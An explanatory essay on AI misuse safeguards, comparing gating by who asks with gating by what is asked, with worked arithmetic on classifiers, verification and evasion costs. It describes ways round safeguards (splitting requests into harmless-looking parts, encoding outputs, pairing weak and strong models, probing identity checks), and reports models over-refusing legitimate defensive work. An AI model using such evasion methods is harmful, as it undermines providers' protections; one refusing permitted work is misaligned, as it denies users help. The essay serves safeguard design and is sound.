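# Gating by Actor or by Action: Two Approaches to AI Safeguards

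## What it means to gate by actor or by action

An AI safeguard is a measure that keeps people from using an AI system to do harm. Many safeguards work as gates that allow or block requests, such as a question to a chatbot or an order for chips. Whoever builds the gate has to choose whether to base that decision on who is asking or on what they are asking for. Companies that offer AI models, businesses that run AI agents, and governments that regulate chips and developers all face this choice.

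*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) opens by asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. Both would ask in the same words and want the same reply. The request is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate and harmful ends equally well, so its text is not enough to determine whether answering is safe.

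An action-level safeguard decides by what someone requests, produces or does, regardless of who they are. The provider must therefore either block the antibody question, which denies the vaccine researcher an answer, or allow it, which gives the attacker the answer too, and perhaps more than that answer. A model would probably refuse to explain how to modify a virus so that it avoids immune detection, but an attacker can use decomposition, which means splitting that request into parts that each look harmless, such as the antibody question.

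An actor-level safeguard grants or refuses access based on who the user, customer, agent or company is. In its pure form, it checks people before giving them access, say for a laboratory affiliation, and doesn't screen what they ask afterwards. A vaccine researcher would get an answer, but a school student who wants to know what a virus is would be needlessly refused. An attacker using a researcher's login could get an answer to any question.

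A combined gate considers both the action and the actor. In Wybitul's version, the system first checks whether the model's output falls into a sensitive category. If it does, the system checks whether the user holds the credential for that category. The student gets the textbook material, the certified researcher gets the antibody material, and anyone else gets a message saying which verification they would need.

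### The access matrix

Computer scientists worked out the logic of such gates half a century ago, for computers that many people shared. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, wanted to keep one user's malice or error from harming the others, and described the problem with a table called the access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, meaning whoever or whatever wants access (Lampson calls it a "domain"), and each column stands for an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the row's subject has over the column's object. In Lampson's sample matrix, subject 1 owns file 1, can read and write it, and has given subjects 2 and 3 the right to read it.

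Wybitul's biology example fits the same form:

| | Basic knowledge | Gene-editing protocols | Viral surface proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous user | answer | refuse | refuse |
| User with verified ID | answer | answer | refuse |
| User with biosafety certification | answer | answer | answer |

This is a combined gate, because the decision, g(i, j), depends on both the row i and the column j. A pure action-level gate is the special case where g depends only on j, so every row of the table is identical. A pure actor-level gate is the special case where g depends only on i, so all the entries in a row are the same and a person is allowed either everything or nothing. In theory, a combined gate can always do at least as well as either pure gate, since it can reproduce both, but in practice its operator has to establish two facts instead of one and can get either wrong.

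Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so Lampson considered it impractical to store all of it. One alternative is to store it by column, so that each object carries an access control list of the subjects who may use it and what they may do. The other is to store it by row, so that each subject holds unforgeable tokens, called capabilities, that each identify an object and the rights over it. Miller (1999), in lecture slides on operating systems, likens the second arrangement to a key ring and suggests that it may suit widely distributed systems where no central authority can check every request.

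The two methods store the same matrix, but they behave differently when something goes wrong. The owner of a list can see who has access and remove a name. Someone who has handed out tokens must track them down, and holders may pass them on. Lampson dealt with this sharing by attaching a "copy flag" to each right, which controls whether its holder may give the right to others. Many systems use both methods: they check a name against a list when the user opens a file, then issue a token that covers every later use. Logging in to a chatbot works in much the same way.

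Two of Lampson's assumptions fit AI poorly, and one of them concerns identity. In the idealised machine of the 1971 paper, the system adds the sender's number to each message. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient sees 6389, 31, 45, 9, and the sender cannot change the first number. When a chatbot user types "I am a virologist", the claim is in the part of the message that the sender controls. The system does supply an account number, but that only identifies an account, which other people may be using. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, lists credential sharing, spoofing and the difficulty of verifying intent from identity alone among the obstacles to gating by user.

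The other assumption is that the system can tell which column a request belongs to. A program requests a file by name, but an English sentence has no label such as "viral surface proteins, high risk", so a person or a program has to guess the category and will sometimes guess wrong.

### Where the choice comes up

A company that has trained a model can publish its weights, the numbers that make the model work, or keep them on its own servers and let people use the model over the internet. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced the term "structured access" for the second option when the provider controls the service, so that it can set terms, monitor use and withdraw access. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

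The proposal responded to the habit of treating AI safety at release as a question of which information to publish. Researchers at Microsoft had tried that with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They released the model without the final piece of code, which produces text. Users either got no text or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the full chatbot. Shevlane argues that there is no "sweet spot" at which users know enough to do only good things with a model. Information also spreads from one recipient to the next, and nobody can take it back.

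Under structured access, the provider needs controls on how people use the model, and further controls that stop users from removing the first set by retraining or copying the model. The early example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3. OpenAI approved the users, but it also sorted the uses: extracting keywords from a passage was generally fine, spam was forbidden, and social media posts needed a case-by-case decision. Structured access therefore included action-level controls from the start, although it sounds like an actor-level idea and Shevlane does suggest different tiers for different types of actor.

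Once a user has access, the provider still has to decide what the model will answer. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A classifier is a separate component that scores inputs or outputs for harm and can block or reroute them. Both are normally action-level, though the distinction easily blurs. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list the inputs that a misuse detector could take, from the current prompt through the user's past conversations to background information about the user. A detector that uses all of them assesses the person as well as the request.

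The matrix applies again, in something like its original form, to AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a payment system. Lampson had already noted that every reason for protecting users from each other also holds for programs. A business can give a particular agent rights, such as permission to open the payroll files, or it can gate a type of action, such as by requiring approval before any agent sends money. Checking the agent's identity is of limited help against prompt injection, where an agent obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page or an email as if its user had given them, because the agent's credentials are still valid.

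Earlier in the chain, developers buy the chips they use to train models or rent them from cloud companies. A seller can check the customer's name and country, or the size and nature of the computing job. Lawmakers face a similar choice when they decide whom a law covers. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that the amount of computation used to train a model is relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and relates directly to the underlying hardware.

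### Three yardsticks

A false positive is a legitimate user or act that the gate blocks. When a model does the blocking, people also call this an over-refusal. A false negative is a harmful user or act that the gate lets through. Making the gate stricter usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and loosening it usually has the opposite effect.

Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests blocked by a seemingly accurate gate can be harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and that a gate blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

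Companies rarely publish enough information for outsiders to do this calculation for a real system. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, says that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. Because that figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, it sets an upper limit on the share of sessions with a mistaken block. It doesn't show how many harmful requests got through.

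Evasion cost is the money, time and skill an attacker needs to get past a gate, and the risk they must take. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's survey from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4, gives two early figures. One study found that anyone could undo the safety training of several downloadable Llama models for under $200. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) worked on GPT-4, which ran on OpenAI's servers, within 24 hours of its release, after six months of safety work.

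The effort needed to beat a gate also differs between the two kinds. An attacker has to buy, borrow or steal an identity to get past an actor-level gate. This may mean committing fraud and leaving a trail, but the attacker can then use everything behind the gate until someone notices. Beating an action-level gate requires a wording that works. The first person to find one puts in most of the effort, and can then post it online for everyone else.

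### Who leans which way

Proposals for structured access tend to gate by actor. Examples include *Structured Access* and, more recently, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The latter proposes narrowing access as a system's capability and potential for harm grow, from anonymous use of deliberately limited models to use of frontier models by vetted organisations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) proposes applying legal rules to large developers, partly because companies change more slowly than models.

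Shevlane concedes that this gives power to whoever does the vetting, but answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. Shevlane adds that open release lets each user do as they like with a model but gives them no say over what others do with it. The point about open release is fair, but the first answer depends on institutions that Shevlane could only propose in 2022.

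Others would apply the same content rules to everyone. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, tested a request to search a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password", download them and wipe the last day's logs. Three frontier models refused the request after one preamble and complied after another, although the actions were identical. Linder and colleagues want providers to ignore the stated purpose and score the technical substance: how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much harm could follow, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. They accept that an attacker can defeat this scoring by splitting up a request, and they call the scoring necessary but not sufficient.

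Wybitul and Linder both start by observing that a user's own account of their purpose is worthless as evidence because anyone can make it up. Wybitul concludes that the provider should get better evidence about the user, while Linder and colleagues rely mainly on the request. Much of the disagreement is about whether providers can get good evidence about users without too much burden, which probably varies a lot between fields.

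In policy, supporters of action-level gating want rules on how AI is used. a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, a statement from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that burdens on development would give large companies another advantage over small ones, and that past technology laws regulated browsers and websites but not the underlying protocols. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it has a financial interest in the outcome. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, reaches a similar conclusion on grounds of feasibility, arguing that governments are already regulating domestic applications of AI, whereas compliance with rules on frontier development is hard to verify.

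Most real systems mix the two. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered with two levels of access. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the cybersecurity route, a trusted access programme in which vetted users meet fewer blocks. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tests a way to build the division into the network itself, by isolating dual-use capabilities so that a developer can serve different variants without training a separate model for each group of users. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. Clifford describes a cruder mixture that restricts actors based on their past actions. A user who keeps triggering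 the content filter gets a warning, then reduced access or a ban.

Governments can also swap one kind of gate for the other, as *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports. In June 2026 the US government put export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, on both models after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the two models worldwide. The government first restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, and lifted the controls entirely after 19 days. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the restrictions now mainly affect programmers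 rather than every user of the model.

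## Working out which kind of gate suits a given harm

The dispute over Fable 5 began with a restriction on who could use the model and ended with a classifier that screens what users ask. Which kind of gate suits a harm better depends on whether the harm comes from a single act, the purpose behind the act, or the accumulation of many acts. The gate's designer needs different information in each case.

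### Act, purpose or accumulation

A designer can start by imagining the most trustworthy person who might plausibly make the request. If the provider should refuse even that person, the harm lies in the act. In one of Linder and colleagues' sample prompts, a user tells an AI agent to connect to a remote Windows machine and run a script that encrypts everything in a system folder. Their experts judged that legitimate users almost never do this. The provider can decide from the request alone, so an identity check would add expense and very little protection.

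If a trustworthy person should get an answer that others shouldn't, the harm depends on the user's purpose. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, a guide to refusal policy from an AI security company, gives the example of a question about exploiting heap overflows, a type of memory error. The question could come from a researcher working on defences or a well-resourced hacking group. To tell them apart, the gate needs information about the user, such as their employer, permission to test the system in question, or history with the provider.

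The designer should also ask whether someone could cause the harm by combining pieces that the provider would give to any stranger. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that the separate functions of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, can each be harmless. The sign of an attack is that one person has collected all of them. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a provider's ability to stop such an attack without blocking many ordinary users depends on how well it can tell which requests belong together.

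The same harm can fall into more than one category. A direct request for ransomware is a harmful act, but if a classifier blocks it, the attacker can split it into smaller requests. Purpose also matters if a company has hired someone to simulate a ransomware attack on its own network. The designer therefore has to ask these questions about each route to the harm, and may need a different gate on each.

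Where purpose matters, Irregular suggests looking at how advanced the requested technique is. Gating techniques up to about undergraduate level achieves little, because many people have a use for them and can find them elsewhere. Expert techniques are good candidates for an actor-level gate. Fewer people want them, and most of those people work for known organisations and can pass an identity check, so the gate would inconvenience relatively few legitimate users.

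A provider can also consider timing. It might refuse to write an attack on a software flaw that became public this week, but agree to write one for an old flaw that most systems have already patched. Irregular lists three options between answering and refusing: answer and monitor, answer after verification, and refuse and monitor.

### What a credential proves

Wybitul argues for checking users because the text of a dual-use request is ambiguous and any stated purpose may be invented. This argument applies to harms that depend on the user's purpose. Some safety systems try to infer that purpose from the earlier conversation, but the user wrote that too, so it may also be invented.

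Judging requests by their wording also hurts honest users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety-trained models tend to refuse authorised defensive work when its wording resembles an attack. A defender who describes the job plainly can therefore get less help than an attacker with a good cover story.

Still, the content of a request is often evidence of its likely purpose. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for ways to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and one on a Cisco network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same category, but the experts rated the Windows request as common among legitimate users and the Cisco one as uncommon and riskier. Without knowing anything about the user, a provider could reasonably treat the two requests differently, but it couldn't distinguish between two people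 who send the same words.

Wybitul proposes identity checks, institutional affiliations and government certificates, which are harder to fake than a typed claim. They show who someone is, where they work and what training they have, but not what they intend to do. A biosafety certificate is evidence that its holder knows how to handle dangerous material, but the holder may still want to misuse it, or may have lent the account to someone who does. Wybitul says ordinary identity checks mainly create a record for later investigation and deter people who fear being traced.

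An older case shows the difference between checking a person and checking what they are doing. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a study of airline security, describes how Ahmed Ressam took a ferry from Canada to the United States in December 1999 with explosives meant for Los Angeles airport. French and Canadian police wanted him, but he carried papers in another name, and a background check on that name found nothing. When the ferry arrived, the customs officer Diana Dean noticed he seemed nervous and decided on a closer inspection. Officials then found the explosives in the boot of his car.

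### A worked example

A credential can be useful evidence without proving intent. Take a provider that receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier flags 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the legitimate ones. Verification passes 90% of legitimate users and 20% of malicious users, and every user sends the same number of requests. These rates are only illustrative, and real classifiers' error rates vary. The provider could use the two checks in four ways:

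| Rule | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious requests let through |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 9,990 | 50 |
| Verification alone | 99,900 | 200 |
| Flagged requests pass if the user is verified | 999 | 240 |
| Every request must pass both checks | 108,891 | 10 |

When verification can clear a flagged request, the provider blocks 999 of the 9,990 flagged legitimate requests, because 10% of their senders fail verification. It lets through the 50 malicious requests that the classifier missed and 20% of the 950 that it caught, for a total of 240. When every request must instead pass both checks, a legitimate request succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 and a malicious one with probability 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01.

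At these rates, verification alone admits more malicious requests and blocks more legitimate ones than the classifier alone. The choice among the other three rules depends on how harmful a malicious request is. Compared with the classifier alone, letting verified users through blocks 8,991 fewer legitimate requests and admits 190 more malicious ones, a ratio of about 47 to 1. Requiring both checks stops 40 more malicious requests than the classifier alone but blocks 98,901 more legitimate ones, or about 2,473 for each additional malicious request stopped.

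A provider that considers one harmful answer less bad than 47 wrongful refusals should therefore let verification clear flagged requests. One that considers it worse than 2,473 wrongful refusals should require both checks, and one whose judgment falls in between should use the classifier alone. Help with spam might fall in the lowest range and help with a pandemic pathogen in the highest.

Verification also helps predict whether a flagged request is malicious. Of the 9,181 flagged requests from verified users, 190 (2%) are malicious, compared with 760 of the 1,759 (43%) from unverified users. Still, more than half of the flagged requests from unverified users are legitimate.

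Wybitul argues that offering verification only for requests the provider would otherwise refuse clearly benefits users, and need not reduce safety if the requirements deter nearly all adversaries. In the example, to admit no more than ten extra malicious requests, the requirements would have to be strict enough that only about 1% of malicious users pass, instead of 20%.

Requiring both checks blocks fewer legitimate requests if the provider does so only for a narrow subject. From a dataset of a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, Wybitul estimates that 0.85% of queries concern the biology of pathogens. If the example's rates held within that subject, requiring both checks there would block roughly 930 legitimate requests out of every million the provider receives, instead of 108,891.

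#### Where independence fails

The figures for the two combined rules assume that passing one check does not make a user any more or less likely to pass the other within each group, legitimate or malicious.

This assumption probably doesn't hold for attackers, since someone with the patience and money to obtain a false credential may also be good at finding wording that gets past the classifier. In the extreme case where everyone who can beat the classifier can also pass verification, requiring both checks would let through 50 malicious requests instead of 10, as many as the classifier alone.

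The assumption can be wrong in either direction for legitimate users. University virologists and freelance security researchers both ask questions that a classifier is likely to flag. Many virologists hold credentials, and if most flagged legitimate users are like them, the 999 wrongful blocks would fall towards zero. Freelance security researchers may have no employer to vouch for them, and if none of the flagged legitimate users could pass verification, all 9,990 requests would stay blocked.

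The averages also don't show how much the harm can vary from case to case. Verification applies to people, and a person who passes can send many requests. If ten attackers each sent 100 of the 1,000 malicious requests, verification alone would let through 200 on average, but the number in any one case could be zero or several hundred.

### Splitting the task

The example treats the classifier's 95% detection rate as fixed, but attackers can lower it by splitting up their requests (decomposition). If this reduced the rate to 20%, the classifier alone would let through 800 malicious requests. Requiring both checks would let through 160, up from 10.

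Glukhov and colleagues described this as an attack with "mosaic prompts". The attacker asks for each piece in a separate conversation. The attacker must know how the pieces fit together, although the model may explain that too.

They also argue that content screening has a limit even for a single reply. A user can ask a model to encode its answer in a way the user can reverse. An encoded forbidden answer is as harmful as the original, so a consistent screener would have to block it. But the screener has no information about which codes the user can reverse, and for any harmless text, some code turns a forbidden answer into exactly that text, so the screener can be consistent only by blocking everything or nothing.

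The proof assumes a model that can apply any code accurately and a screener that sees only the output. It shows that screening cannot be perfect in the worst case, a much weaker claim than that classifiers usually fail. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that providers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and use that field's tools, including access controls and user monitoring.

In a follow-up, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) automated the splitting by having one model turn a forbidden question into several innocent-looking ones and send them to a second, protected model. The attacking model extracted the useful part of each reply, used it to write further questions, and then combined these parts into an answer.

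To measure the harm, they compared the attacking model's confidence in the correct answer before and after the whole exchange:

leakage = p(after) × log[p(after) / p(before)]

The first factor gives more weight to attacks that leave the attacker confident of the right answer. Raising that confidence from 10% to 90% counts a hundred times as much as raising it from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold increases. This treats harm as cumulative, whereas most tests at the time checked whether any single reply was forbidden.

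On multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry, splitting the question extracted more information than a standard jailbreaking method and set off the safety filter less often. The models were small by current standards, so the result is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measure of today's systems. Glukhov and colleagues also proved that any defence which guarantees a limit on this leakage makes the model less useful to legitimate users. One such defence returns blank replies at random, more often when a reply could leak more. A vaccine researcher who asks the same question as an attacker would get blanks just as often.

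An attacker can also divide a task between models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but harmless part of a task to a strong model that refused malicious requests, and the easy but malicious part to a weaker model that didn't. In one experiment, the strong model wrote a secure program, such as a tool for uploading files, and the weak model added a security hole. The best pair succeeded in about four cases out of ten, while each of its models rarely succeeded alone. The strong model never produced anything harmful, so even a perfect classifier on its outputs would have had nothing to block.

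This also limits monitors that look for decomposition. If the attacker runs the weak model on their own computer, the strong model's provider sees only requests for secure code. Even if the provider linked every request to the right person, it would not see the rest of the plan.

Providers can gate the components as well as the finished product. Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose lists of controlled chemicals include precursors to chemical weapons. However, as Wybitul acknowledges, some harmful knowledge may break down into parts that are all essential to harmless work. Gating those parts would mostly affect legitimate users.

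### Finding someone who passes

An actor-level gate has a different weakness, because a group needs only one member who can get through it. Chakrabarti and Strauss analysed this problem in the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which the US aviation authority deployed in 1999 to choose airline passengers for extra searches. CAPS compared each passenger's data with a secret profile of likely terrorists, but passengers could see whether staff had singled them out.

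A terrorist group could therefore send its members on ordinary flights, carrying nothing illegal, and note who got extra attention. Flagged members would lose little, because they had done nothing wrong on the flight. The group could repeat this until it found a member the system consistently failed to flag, then send that person with a weapon. Chakrabarti and Strauss named the method after a carnival booth, where anyone can step up and see if they win.

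They compared profiling with searching people at random. In their model, staff can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. A thorough search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time, and ordinary screening catches one 25% of the time. With random selection, the overall chance of catching the attacker is:

0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 29%

Under CAPS, staff search 2% of passengers at random and the 6% who best match the profile. If the profile picks the attacker with probability c, the chance of catching them is:

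0.02 × 0.75 + c × 0.75 + (0.98 − c) × 0.25 = 26% + 0.5c

The two systems are equally likely to catch the attacker when c is 6%, the share of all passengers that the profile picks. Profiling therefore helps only if it is more likely to pick the attacker than an average passenger. If the group has found someone the profile never picks, c is zero and the chance of catching them falls to 26%, which is worse than random selection.

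Chakrabarti and Strauss also simulated groups that tested the system a limited number of times. After four test flights without a flag, an attacker was less likely to be caught under CAPS than under random selection, and after six the profile was useless. This held even when they made the profile much better at separating terrorists from other passengers.

The difference between 29% and 26% is small, and it depends on arbitrarily chosen detection rates. The count of test flights also leaves out recruits who failed along the way, and a more accurate profile would increase their number. The analysis assumes that the group has enough varied members and the profile stays the same while they test it. Profiling could work well against a lone attacker who cannot test the system. If c were 30%, CAPS would catch 41% of attackers.

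The same problem applies to AI providers that verify users. In the worked example, a malicious user has a 20% chance of passing verification. If ten members of a group apply and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The others can then send requests through that member's account. A pass rate that looks low for individuals can offer little protection against a group, unless applying is expensive or the provider notices that the applications are connected.

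One remedy is to improve the check everyone goes through. In the model by Chakrabarti and Strauss, raising the detection rate of ordinary screening from 25% to 40% increases the random system's overall detection rate from 29% to 42.8%, because ordinary screening covers 92% of passengers. An AI provider could similarly keep a classifier running on verified users, perhaps at a looser setting, and review some of their requests at random.

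### What evasion costs

An attacker who has a choice of routes will normally take the cheapest. Let *a* be the cost of getting past the action check, *i* the cost of getting past the identity check, and *o* the cost of doing the same job with an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. The attacker's cost is then:

- **If either check can clear a request:** the smallest of *a*, *i* and *o*
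- **If a request must pass both checks:** roughly *a* + *i*, or *o* if that is smaller

Suppose it costs $500 to find wording that gets past the classifier and $200 to get an identity that passes verification. If either one is enough, the attacker pays $200. Improving the classifier until it costs $1,000 to beat would make no difference, because the attacker would still buy the identity. If the attacker needs both, the cost is about $700. But if an open-weight model can do the job for $300, the attacker will use that instead and avoid both checks.

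The $700 total is approximate. It may be lower if the attacker uses a stolen account with a long history of security research, which supplies the identity and makes suspicious questions look more ordinary. It may be higher if the provider bans accounts after failed attempts. An attacker who loses four $200 identities while looking for wording that works, then succeeds with a fifth, pays $1,500. Once somebody has posted that wording online, other attackers pay mainly for the identity.

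### Open-weight models as a ceiling

Open-weight models limit how hard a gate can be to evade, because users can run them without going through a provider and can train away their refusals.

The price of some harmful tasks is already known. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 test of GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Researchers gave the model security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users, and it turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. No matter how good its gate is, the provider of a closed model cannot make that task much more expensive for an attacker who can run GLM 5.3.

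The ceiling applies only to tasks that open-weight models can do. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the gap was 177 days. In May, Epoch AI had estimated an average gap of four months.

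The gap is often longer for cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model it tested in summer 2026 was four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months.

A few months can make a large difference to what an attacker can do. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a test of whether models could build a complete attack from a known vulnerability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%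 overall, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%.

A gate on the newest closed models can make the most advanced attacks much harder, but probably only for a few months. During that time, defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. As the gap between closed and open-weight models narrows, defenders have less time to prepare. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* attributes this concern to AISI. Attackers can also combine the two kinds of model, as Jones and colleagues did, and use the closed one only for parts that look harmless. So even an open-weight model that cannot do the whole job may make the closed model's classifier easier to get past.

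Where the ceiling is too low to deter anyone, a gate outside the model may work better. For biological weapons, *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post from July 2026, recommends first gating physical steps, such as ordering DNA or buying specialised equipment and controlled materials. An attacker has to take those steps whether the model is open or closed. An attack entirely in software, like the ones on Firefox, may involve no such step, so the best protection may be to get the fix to users sooner.

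## Screening what is asked: refusal training and classifiers

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can screen every request and every answer, which nobody can do once the weights are public. The provider builds an action-level gate by writing a policy, training the model to follow it, and adding classifiers for the cases where the training fails. It also has to choose how suspicious a request must look before a classifier flags it, and what happens after a request is flagged.

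### Writing the policy

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published the policy behind the model's cybersecurity classifiers. It has four categories:

| Category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | block |
| High-risk dual use | testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | block for now |
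| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | debugging, installing patches, analysing logs or captured malware | allow |

Even some of the prohibited acts have legitimate uses. Security teams regularly practise hiding from antivirus software, for example. Anthropic prohibits such acts because they help attackers far more than defenders, or because they could do so much damage. In the high-risk category, whether a request is legitimate depends on who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier can't establish either, so Anthropic chose to block the whole category until it had better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

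The policy also depends on what other models can do. If many widely available models can find a particular software flaw, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find it too, because blocking it would hinder defenders and barely slow attackers. Anthropic therefore has to adjust what it blocks whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

Anthropic applies the same reasoning to jailbreaks in a draft severity scale. A jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy the jailbreak is to find. Log4Shell, for example, is a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious. The same output today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

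*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a change in OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing. Under the older rule, the model refused any prompt that sought, or closely resembled, instructions for wrongdoing. Under the newer rule, the test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. Someone who asks how car thieves work can get an overview of well-known methods, but no detailed instructions.

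### Training the model

Older refusal training taught a model to sort prompts into safe and unsafe, so whether it answered could depend on a prompt's wording. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 two prompts that asked for the same technical information about fireworks. The model answered one in full but refused the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously.

Their alternative, safe completions, trains the model to judge its answer instead. OpenAI first used it in GPT-5. In the first stage, a model reads each prompt together with the relevant policy and chooses one of three responses: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. A second model discards unsafe examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining answers, so it learns to apply the policy without being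 shown it.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training favours those that earn a high reward:

reward = *h* × *s*

Here *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the safety policy, both scored from 0 to 1. Suppose a full set of dangerous instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview.

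The formula doesn't guarantee that the model stays within the policy. An answer with a minor violation might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, and its reward of 0.72 would be higher than the overview's. Whether this happens depends largely on how harshly the grader scores small violations.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, and gave them about 9,000 prompts sampled from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version did better on dual-use prompts and about equally well on openly malicious ones. On a separate set of 2,000 prompts, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. The clearest gain was in helpfulness, with reviewers finding the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained one 30%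 of the time.

Safe completions also seem to make failures less serious. Among GPT-5's unsafe answers to biology prompts, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so the new training may not account for the whole difference.

Developers have kept working on both the tone and the reliability of refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to steer refusals towards explanations and alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the time on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

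Comparisons like this can overstate the newer model's robustness, because the fixed jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use prompts that OpenAI's attacking models wrote specifically to defeat earlier models. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give an attacker an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also runs a test that a model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series. All these tests leave out the classifiers that OpenAI adds in production.

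### Building classifiers from written rules

Anthropic's researchers developed a way to train such classifiers without collecting thousands of real harmful requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describes what to allow and what to block. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of school chemistry and lists of common medicines, and restricts help with buying or purifying controlled chemicals. The list of harmless topics is essential for limiting false positives. The researchers then turn the rules into classifiers in five steps:

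1. A model without safety training writes questions that cover every category in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals.
2. The researchers vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and combining them with known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms.
3. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new ones, which become further training examples.
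4. The researchers add ordinary prompts and answers, collected from contractors, to reduce false positives.
5. They train one language model to screen prompts and another to screen answers.

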